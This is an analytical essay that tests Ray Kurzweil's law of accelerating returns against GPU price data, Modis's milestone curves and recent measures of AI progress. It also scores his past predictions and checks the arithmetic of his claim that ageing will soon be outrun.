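The formula predicts how much computing $1,000 will buy. It gives about one calculation a day in 1900, 2.5 billion a second in 2000, and 10¹⁶ a second "around the year 2023". *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* treats 10¹⁶ as the capacity of one human brain, so the 10²⁶ predicted by 2049 would be enough for ten billion brains. This estimate assumes that a simulation only has to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second (10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 100 signals a second × 1,000 calculations per signal).

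An error in the brain estimate would matter little if the trend held. The formula reaches 10¹⁹ in about 2031, so raising the target a thousandfold delays the date by less than nine years. The trend matters far more, and Nvidia's published specifications and launch prices for its best consumer graphics cards allow a rough test of it. The result depends on precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips can calculate much faster with fewer digits, and many AI models tolerate the lower precision well.

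| Card and launch price | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, October 2022, $1,599 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 190 times |
| RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 24 times |
| RTX 5090, January 2025, $1,999 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 190 times |
| RTX 5090 | 4-bit, skipping some zeros | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 times |

Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would cut each shortfall by a third or more, but the prices exclude the computer needed to run the card. On any reasonable accounting, hardware fell short of 10¹⁶ in 2023. At 32-bit precision, it was at the level Kurzweil's formula gives for about 2016.

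This is still about a thousandfold improvement on the formula's figure for 2005. But it amounts to a doubling roughly every 21 months, while the formula required a doubling time of about a year that kept getting shorter. Growth was exponential, but the formula also required the growth rate itself to rise exponentially, and it did not. Between the two cards, 32-bit performance per dollar at launch did not improve at all, and nearly all the gain came from using lower-precision numbers. Engineers can't repeat that many times, since they have already gone from 32 bits to four.

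In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses a lower brain estimate of about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. By that standard, a 2022 graphics card comes close to one brain at 32-bit precision and easily exceeds it at 8-bit, so the forecast of a brain's worth of computing at a consumer price by 2023 looks about right. The new estimate may well be better, but the growth formula is still wrong, because it implies that $1,000 would have bought 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2016 or 2017.

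### Twenty-eight milestones

Kurzweil's longest charts go back to the beginning of the universe and show the gaps between major events shrinking towards the present. Four of them use milestones collected by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks the milestones suggest that change will slow down.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) describes how he grouped turning points from thirteen sources into 28 clusters. The first is the Big Bang. Later ones include the first stone tools, the invention of agriculture, and a cluster around 1950 that contains the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA. The last, dated to 1995, is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

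To turn a list of dates into a measurement, Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time that passes before the next one. A major change that lasts is more important than one that something else soon displaces. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity that each adds is therefore

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the number of years until the next milestone. With I set to 1, the industrial revolution, 123 years before the cluster of modern physics, cars and aeroplanes, scores 1/123, or 0.008. The 1950 cluster, 45 years before the Internet, scores 0.022.

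Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these scores, plotting them against milestone number rather than date. The exponential curve keeps rising. The logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The amount it adds at each step rises to a peak and then falls, forming a bell shape. Because a score is one divided by a gap, each curve also gives dates for future milestones.

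| Milestone | Date on the exponential fit | Date on the logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis wrote that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential fit had arrived. He said there had been many small milestones, but none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that the complexity of the human world is at its peak and about to decline.

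His result counts against the exponential fit, but that fit is more extreme than anything Kurzweil forecast. Each gap between milestones in the fit is less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022, whereas Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045. The result also counts somewhat against Kurzweil, because he wrote in 2001 that paradigm shifts already took only a few years and that their rate was doubling every decade, which should have produced several by now.

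The logistic fit also has problems. According to Modis, the two curves fit the data about equally well except at the most recent point, so the choice between endless acceleration and imminent decline rested mainly on one milestone. The scores are also only the gaps between events that the compilers chose, so the end of the curve would have looked quite different if they had left out the 1950 cluster or split it into three.

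Modis himself has raised the most damaging objection, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. This alone could make milestones cluster near the present in any such list. An acquaintance once told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone in a thousand years would have heard of either. He now replies that the most important events should still be remembered long afterwards. If he is wrong, the objection undermines Kurzweil's charts as well as his own.

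In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) revises the list to account for the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came ten years earlier than the logistic fit had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential fit had. The new list covers only human history, with 14 milestones starting from the domestication of fire. Modis got 25 of the 128 underlying events from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. His new curve puts the next milestone in 2050–2052, and he again concludes that complexity is at its peak.

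Modis had drawn much the same conclusion in 2002. But by the dates on his old list, the gap between the Internet and AI is 28 years, shorter than the previous gap of 45 years. The observed gaps are still shrinking, and the decline appears only in the future part of the curve. Modis acknowledges that the six most recent milestones largely determine the curve's shape, and a curve with three adjustable constants can fit six points closely without predicting the next one correctly.

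### Adding up S-curves

According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies to predictions of a ceiling by arguing that successive technologies form a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which add up to an exponential.

Successive S-curves can add up to exponential growth, but only if new technologies arrive on time and bring large enough gains. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. If each one raises the ceiling tenfold, the ceilings run 10, 100, 1,000 and the overall path is exponential. If each one adds the same amount, they run 10, 20, 30 and the path is a straight line. If the next technology comes late or never comes, the path flattens. Kurzweil needs to know that future technologies will meet these conditions, and he can't learn that from the S-curves themselves.

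Computing has so far supported Kurzweil's argument. Five technologies followed one another on his chart, and when ordinary processors slowed down, graphics chips and low-precision arithmetic kept some of the growth going. Growth in other fields has not always continued. Airliners became faster for decades, and from 1976 Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but it retired in 2003 and no faster airliner has replaced it. The doubling of coal extraction that Henry Adams relied on also stopped. Kurzweil would say that aircraft and coal are not information technologies. That limit is fair for a law about computers, but he has presented his as a law of evolution since life began.

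Critics who expect a ceiling have the opposite problem, because it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where the top is. Ord writes logistic growth as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than on a true exponential, a difference too small to detect in any real data set. Modis made this mistake when he forecast that internet use would level off near 72% of the population. It has passed 90% in the United States.

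### The recent acceleration in AI

People who think that change has peaked also have to explain recent developments in AI. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should adopt this measure as a common standard. He thinks that training a better predictor produces most of the intelligence that other methods then put to use.

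The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The researcher does the same for every word or word fragment in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A lower score means better prediction. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese press report, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next word or fragment a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

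OpenAI tested 13 models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further reduction in loss usually takes several times more computing than the one before.

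This is the most striking recent evidence for acceleration, but it covers less than a year and only a few models. OpenAI admits that there is little test data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it himself.

The forum commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI had largely failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep part of the line shows delayed progress arriving together, and the slope will ease once OpenAI has caught up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but a sudden catch-up and a lasting acceleration would look the same after nine months, so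 it makes sense to rule out a catch-up before extending the line.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Judged by loss alone, AI would have seemed nearly stagnant during a period of rapid progress, so a sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

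Broader measures show AI progress becoming about twice as fast. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four measures showed an acceleration. The exception was a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

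OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, after showing no such change in 2024. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that it is a mistake to multiply these two changes and conclude that AI now improves four times as fast as it did in 2023. Each company may have gained once from the same technique, at different times.

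The difference matters for Kurzweil because his mechanism is feedback, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. METR thought, without decisive evidence, that AI had probably driven much of Anthropic's gain. There is some sign that AI's help is growing. Huxiu reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A feedback loop should keep shortening the time between improvements, whereas a new training technique should raise the pace once. Each company's data show only one clear break so far, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

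Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI achieves in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google found. He also calculated that the gap was growing. If he is right, AI is improving quickly at real work too, but from a much lower level and more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

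The record since 2022 looks more like Kurzweil's cascade than Modis's single peak. Pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning took over, and then pretraining started to improve again. That supports the looser version of the law, in which people keep finding another method when one slows down. It doesn't yet support a double exponential, which would require the pace to keep rising. The record also covers only four years, while Kurzweil extends his theory back to the Big Bang.

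### Three different curves

In Kurzweil's equations, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and there is no term for how well software works or for anybody's health, memory or happiness. To get from his chart of 49 machines to a better human life, he needs computation to become cheaper, AI to become more capable as a result, and people to become healthier or cleverer as a result of that. Fast progress in one of these steps does not guarantee fast progress in the next.

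Between late 2022 and early 2025, new top-end graphics cards did not improve in 32-bit computing power per dollar, yet progress in AI sped up as companies bought far more chips, used lower-precision numbers and found better ways to train. So if price-performance falls short of Kurzweil's predictions, that is weak evidence against his forecasts for AI. Equally, when he writes that machine intelligence will be billions of times more powerful than human intelligence before the middle of the century, he is comparing only calculating speeds.

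The step from capable AI to better lives is longer. Kurzweil treats biology as another information technology and expects the same law to apply to it, but medicine and brain surgery need not improve at the same exponential rate as chips. Evidence about those fields has to come from their own records, such as how fast life expectancy is rising and how many neurons an implant can reach. A program that halves the time needed to design a drug doesn't shorten the time needed to test it. Kurzweil hopes that drugs will eventually be tested on simulated patients instead, but researchers would still have to check a simulation of ageing against people who had grown old.

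## Scoring the forecasts whose dates have passed

Kurzweil's supporters have a simpler argument than the law of accelerating returns, which is that he has been right before. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, has said for years that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, and Diamandis (2026) put the figure in the title of a newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. The programmer Dan Luu checked a list of predictions that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86% and found that 7% were accurate. Some of the gap comes from using different lists, but most comes from different rules for marking a prediction correct.

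### Rules for marking a forecaster

Anyone scoring a forecaster should fix the list of predictions before checking any of them, because dividing the text differently can change the score even if everyone agrees about what happened. Early in 2010, Kurzweil said that his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contained 108 predictions for 2009. By October, he had counted 147 (*How My Predictions Are Faring*, 2010). The researcher Stuart Armstrong later divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013).

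Compound statements need splitting, but splitting them can give a forecaster credit for unsurprising parts. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two even though nobody had built the intelligent roads. The marker therefore also has to judge how surprising each part was, ideally by comparing it with what other people were predicting at the time. A statement that was already true when the forecaster wrote it should earn no credit.

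Several people with no stake in the result should judge the forecasts separately. Futurists who grade their own predictions tend to give themselves high marks. *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* reports that another futurist rated 66% of their own predictions correct and 22% essentially correct, close to Kurzweil's self-assessment. Luu describes a third who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers on a technology forum gave him zero or one. Judges can also agree too readily, so it would help to show half of them the opposite of each prediction and see whether they agree with that too.

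Scorers should write down a rule for near misses in advance. A reasonable rule would give half credit to a forecast that comes true late, if the delay is no more than a fifth of the time the forecast covered. That allows two years on a ten-year forecast and six on a thirty-year one.

Forecasters can make scoring easier by stating their predictions precisely. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) scored predictions he had made on 1 January 2018. For each, he had predicted that something would happen by a given date, no earlier than a given date, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. Brooks scores his own predictions, but their wording leaves him little room to argue about what he meant.

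### From 94% to 7%

| Who marked | Predictions | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94%, including near misses |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86%, including near misses |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% of judgements, including "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | 30% of judgements, including "weakly true" |
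| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% of judgements, including "weakly true" |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7%, read strictly |

Kurzweil's 86% consists of 115 predictions he called entirely correct and 12 he called "essentially correct". He marked another 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant likely to come true within the next year or two, so he counted some forecasts as successes because he predicted they would soon come true. One of the 12 was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the equipment on a person's desk, and expected to pass it soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* quotes him saying more recently that 86% "were correct within one year", which drops the distinction between what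 had happened and what he expected.

His earlier figure of 94% appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In that article, the science journalist John Rennie complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his other predictions had too many loopholes to fail. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. This was false if taken literally, and if he only meant that people would compute on phones and other small devices, many in the audience could already do so, since the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

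Rennie is less convincing about Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a public, worldwide computer network. He points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals for everyday tasks in 1987. But he also quotes a newspaper article from that year which said the same vision had proved illusory in the United States, so the forecast was still risky in 1990.

Armstrong asked his volunteers to rate each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false. For the 2009 predictions, 42% of the first group's ratings were on the true side and 46% on the false side. The second group, which a colleague recruited separately, gave 30% and 57%. Luu counted only 506 ratings from the first group, about three per prediction, so the exact percentages mean little. Even so, both groups' results were far from Kurzweil's own figure.

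The 2019 exercise was much larger, with 3,078 judgements, and the results were worse. Volunteers marked 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Luu calls this kind of pooled percentage meaningless, because volunteers could skip questions. He prefers to average the marks for each prediction, and by that method only 3 of the 105 count as "true".

The objection is too strong. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 marked every prediction, and they supplied about four-fifths of the judgements. Averaging also pulls marks towards the middle of the scale. If 29 people mark a prediction true and five mark it false, its average rounds to "weakly true". Similarly, 52% of the judgements were "false", but only 32 predictions, about 30% of the list, average out as "false". Luu is right that 12% of judgements differs from 12% of predictions, but Kurzweil does badly on both measures.

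Luu's 7% score for Kurzweil represents 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 out of 62 (11%) with some borderline items included. The predictions came from Wikipedia and covered several of Kurzweil's books, so Luu was not regrading the same 147. The low score is also fairly normal for a futurist under Luu's strict reading, which gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who mostly made predictions about his own industry, scored 50%. That comparison is weaker because Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory.

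### Three predictions under different rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computer displays built into eyeglasses would be "used", with a tiny laser projecting images onto the retina. He marked this correct because Japanese companies had produced such displays and some American soldiers wore them. Luu marked a similar prediction wrong because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use couldn't count as a successful forecast. The disagreement is entirely about what "used" means. The prediction was false if it meant that ordinary people would wear the displays, and close to worthless if it meant only that a few specialists would have them.

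He also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer, that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers, and that keyboards would still be in use. He gave himself "partially correct", mentioning dictation apps that had become popular on phones at the end of 2009. Armstrong marked it false. Splitting the statement into its three claims gives a score of one out of three, because only the claim about keyboards came true. That claim is trivial, and removing it brings the score to zero. Kurzweil also listed "Writers use voice-activated word processing" as a separate prediction, and marked it correct.

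The strict rule can also go wrong. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked this false because the prediction joined the two with "and". Genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, had remained a minor technique, but by 2019 neural networks were running speech recognition, translation and image search for enormous numbers of people. Scoring the two parts separately gives half marks, and the correct half is one of the best predictions in the book. A reader of Armstrong's study remarked that most people in 1999 would have dismissed it.

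Together, these choices can change the score substantially. Armstrong first marked ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, scored the same ten at 10% to 20%.

Independent markers scored the predictions far below 86%. The 7% is a harsh measure of insight, because a half-right prediction about neural networks gets no credit, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who would have spent money based on the predictions as written. Armstrong's results are the best guide to the 1999 book. After ten years, 30% to 42% of his volunteers' judgements were that a prediction was at least weakly true, and after twenty years about a quarter were.

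### Whether he was right but ten years early

Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions are right except for their dates, and he makes a version of this argument himself. In 2002, he and Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 for a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made about the Singularity, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil says that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

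That is fair for a forecast made thirty years ahead, but it is a weaker excuse for one made ten years ahead, especially from someone who took up forecasting to time his products. A forecast that comes true late may also have been far off on its original date. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009. When a critic mocked this, he replied that IBM was already building one for 2012. By his own account, the IBM machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of late 2010.

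Several of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2009 look better now. Phones translate speech, people hold spoken conversations with software, and drones came to dominate much of the fighting in Ukraine. But most of his predictions would stay true once they became true, so almost any such list will score higher over time. Some of the rise may also be unrelated to his theory. He expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019. This happened in many countries in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and much of it later reversed.

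The 2019 predictions offer a better test because they were made twenty years ahead. If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, most of them should be true in 2029. If change happens at half the speed he expects, they will need forty years, and most should still be false until about 2039. Armstrong instead expects some predictions to come true on time, some late and some never.

A research team could test this defence in 2029 by giving the same 105 statements to new judges, with the same scale and instructions. The team should say beforehand what result would support the defence. A rise from 24% to above 60% on the true side of the scale might be enough, while a rise to 35% would not. The judges should also rate predictions that other people made around 1999, to show how much any list's score rises with age.

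Anyone who accepts the defence also has to change Kurzweil's current dates. A ten-year delay moves the Singularity from 2045 to 2055. Half speed moves it to 2085, because the forty years between his 2005 book and 2045 become eighty. Human-level AI is a problem for the defence, because the same corrections move it to 2039 or 2059, and at the moment it looks likely to arrive well before either.

### The forecast of human-level AI by 2029

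This is Kurzweil's best forecast, and it was bold. He recalls in *Ray Kurzweil* that Stanford organised a conference in response to it in 2000, with several hundred AI experts. By his recollection, about 80% agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. The general scepticism, at least, is well known. He has kept to the date ever since. He told Fortune in 2013 that he had "consistently said 2029", and TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports him saying that people would not yet be convinced in 2026.

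The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been less steady. In *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) published an email in which Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. TWiT gives a much more demanding definition that no educated human could meet, in which the AI matches "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time".

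By late 2026, AI systems had solved some well-known open problems in mathematics and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They often outperform an educated person at reading, writing, calculating and coding, and sometimes outperform the best experts. They are much less reliable when doing ordinary work without supervision. In October 2026, according to Huxiu's report of OpenAI's figures, the company's agents finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks without help. AI systems therefore do not yet meet the demanding standard of "any cognitive task".

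So nobody can mark the forecast correct yet. But it has three years left, and the experts' guess of a hundred years already looks much worse. If human-level AI arrived in 2033, Kurzweil would have missed by four years on a thirty-year forecast and would deserve at least the half credit that the near-miss rule allows. He staked money on the prediction in 2002 and has repeated it for more than a quarter of a century, so his admirers didn't pick it out afterwards because it had turned out well.

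Kurzweil was only partly right about how it would happen. IEEE Spectrum describes him as expecting researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain first. Instead, companies trained very large neural networks on text and then rewarded them for solving problems, while much of the brain remained a mystery. His more general prediction that abundant computing power would lead to machine intelligence has held up very well. The detailed study of the brain that he expected matters more for his plans to copy brains or connect them to computers, and the success of language models does little to advance those plans.

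### Better on software than on bodies

A commenter on Armstrong's study who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. The 2019 results broadly fit this. The judges agreed unanimously on only five predictions, all of which they marked false. All five concerned virtual reality so convincing that people could touch each other at a distance or mistake a projection for someone in the room. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotube lattices to replace silicon as the main computing material, and paper books to be almost obsolete.

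The split between software and bodies is not clean. It is an impression from reading the lists, and nobody has properly measured it. When someone searched the 2019 judgements statistically for clusters, the strongest pattern explained only 14% of the variation. The two highest-scoring predictions for 2019 were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes were mostly safe statements of this kind, such as that the world economy would not collapse.

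There are still good reasons to expect it. A company can send better software to a billion phones overnight, but a new treatment has to go through trials, and a new habit depends on people wanting it. Video meetings were technically easy for years before the pandemic, but most people still preferred to meet in person.

Kurzweil also predicted a medical outcome correctly, but it is doubtful that the cause he named produced it. He predicted that by 2009 bioengineered treatments would have reduced deaths from cancer and heart disease. Death rates did fall, by 19% for heart disease between 1999 and 2006 and by 11% for cancer between 1999 and 2007, and he marked the prediction correct. But he attributed the falls largely to better scans and to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, only some of which he described as early examples of bioengineering. Rennie says Kurzweil is having it both ways,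 because the book also contains an imaginary conversation in which a woman from the future tells him that bioengineered treatments have stopped most cancers from being major killers, and he replies that he wasn't willing to predict that.

His bolder claims about the body have fared worse. He expected robotic legs to let paraplegic people walk by the early 2000s, but Luu found no meaningful use of them even in 2022. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019. His date for outrunning ageing has moved from 2011 to around 2032.

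Kurzweil's forecasts about external tools therefore deserve more trust than his forecasts about changing people. He would answer that biology advanced slowly only until it became an information technology, and that progress will now be exponential. But he wrote in 2010 that medicine had "just undergone" that transformation, so the faster progress should have begun to show in the sixteen years since.

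## Checking the claim that ageing will soon be outrun

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity soon, giving back at least a year of life for every year that passes. If biology had begun to advance at the pace of computing, people should by now be living noticeably longer. His claim is easier to check than most, because governments have counted deaths by age for more than a century. We can use their records to compare how fast death rates have fallen with how fast they would have to fall to reach escape velocity.

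### De Grey's cliff

The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits the phrase to Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist of ageing, who coined it in 2004. His journal article that year, *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), used the name "actuarial escape velocity" and compared growing old to walking off a cliff. In this comparison, medicine is a jet pack. A weak one only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the person away from the ground.

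On this view, medicine doesn't have to cure everything at once. De Grey reasoned that treatments adding 30% to healthy lifespan would give the first people to receive them about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop better ones. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, gives a milder example from ordinary medicine. A child of the 1950s might have escaped polio through the new vaccine, avoided a heart attack in the 2000s by taking statins, and lived to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

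Small differences in age could then matter enormously. People slightly too old for the first treatments would spend their extra years frail and die anyway, while people a little younger would never become frail. De Grey concluded that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Similarly, Nautilus reports that Kurzweil says in his 2024 book that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

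De Grey was more cautious about dates, and thought effective human treatments were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. But he expected that within ten years, with about $100 million a year, researchers could treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their lives. The ten years passed and nobody had produced such mice, though his programme never had that much money.

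### From 2011 to 2032

Kurzweil's date has moved several times.

| When he gave it | Date for escape velocity |
|---|---|
| 2001 essay | Within ten years |
| Early 2024 interview | 2029 |
| 2024 book | Around 2030, for "the most diligent and informed people" |
| Interview about the book | Around 2029 to 2035 |
| March 2025 talk | Around 2032 |
| October 2025 lecture | Roughly 2032 |

The range comes from BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, and the last entry from MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. Later press reports give conflicting dates. A Ukrainian news report from November 2026, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), gave 2029, but its quotation matches what Kurzweil told a venture capital firm in early 2024, in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. A Russian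 report from October, Antipov's *Год прожит — год возвращён* (2026), gave 2032 and linked to an interview Kurzweil had given that February. His current date is therefore 2032.

In 2001, Kurzweil said escape velocity was ten years away, and in October 2025 he said it was about seven years away. Over those 24 years, he pushed the predicted date back by about 21 years. In 2009 he also predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter about his ideas, notes that this doesn't seem to have worked out.

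He has also changed his mind about who will benefit. When the Bessemer interviewer suggested that everyone in the room could reach escape velocity, he agreed. The book and the later talks limit the benefit, at least at first, to people who follow the science closely. The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test, because national statistics don't identify those people.

Other optimists give later dates. According to Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’*, de Grey now gives about even odds for the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

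### Four months a year

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year" to human longevity every year. He now puts the gain at about four months a year. By his own figures, the gain has shrunk over a period when his theory required it to accelerate steeply.

Both figures are too high for the United States. Life expectancy at birth rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.8 in 2019, and life expectancy at 65 rose from 17.6 to 19.6. Each rose by little more than a month a year, while Steele puts the usual gain at a couple of months.

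Kurzweil doesn't explain where the four months come from, but they may be an average over the whole of modern medicine. In the Barcelona talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that life expectancy was 40 in 1900 and is now approaching 80, a gain of 3.8 months a year. If this is his source, the figure includes the decades in which vaccines and clean water prevented large numbers of child deaths, a gain that nobody can repeat. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 paper, puts the annual growth of American life expectancy at about 0.3% fifty years earlier (roughly two and a half months a year) and about 0.05% in recent years (roughly two weeks a year).

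Someone could also get back several months a year without medical progress. In a US government life table that 24 Канал cites, a 60-year-old man can expect another 21.79 years and a 61-year-old man another 21.04. A man who survives the year has therefore lived twelve months but lost only nine from his remaining life expectancy (a woman of the same age loses ten). He gains the other three months because he is no longer at risk of dying at 60. Medical progress plays no part in this gain, since the table holds death rates constant.

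This makes Kurzweil's target slightly easier than he says, because medicine would have to add only nine months a year to keep a 60-year-old man's remaining life expectancy constant. That is still several times what medicine adds now.

### Halving every death rate every eight years

An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. In a rich country, a 60-year-old has about a 1% chance of dying within a year. At 68 the risk is about 2%, and at 84 about 8%. Suppose medicine also cuts death rates at every age by a fraction f each year. After t years, the risk facing someone who is 60 today is

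h = 1% × 2^(t/8) × (1 − f)^t

The first factor after the 1% is ageing, and the second is medical progress. The risk stays at 1% only if the two cancel out, which requires 1 − f to equal 2^(−1/8), or 0.917. Death rates at every age therefore have to fall by 8.3% a year. De Grey's figure of 10% is a little higher because he assumed that risk rises faster with age.

To keep pace with ageing, medicine has to halve the death rate at every age once every eight years. By this arithmetic, curing a disease that causes a quarter of all deaths would provide a one-time offset of a little over three years of ageing, even though it would be one of the greatest achievements in medical history.

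The formula also gives the average number of years that a 60-year-old has left at different rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly risk of dying at 84 | Average years left at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 22 |
| 2% | 4.9% | 26 |
| 4% | 3% | 31 |
| 6% | 1.8% | 42 |
| 8.3% | 1% | 100 |

Raising the yearly fall in death rates from nothing to 4% adds only nine years, but going from 4% to 8.3% adds nearly seventy. This is why escape velocity attracts people who find ordinary medical progress disappointing. But the last row holds only if the falls never stop. By the time today's 60-year-old turned 100, the death rate among 100-year-olds would have to be 1/32 of today's level.

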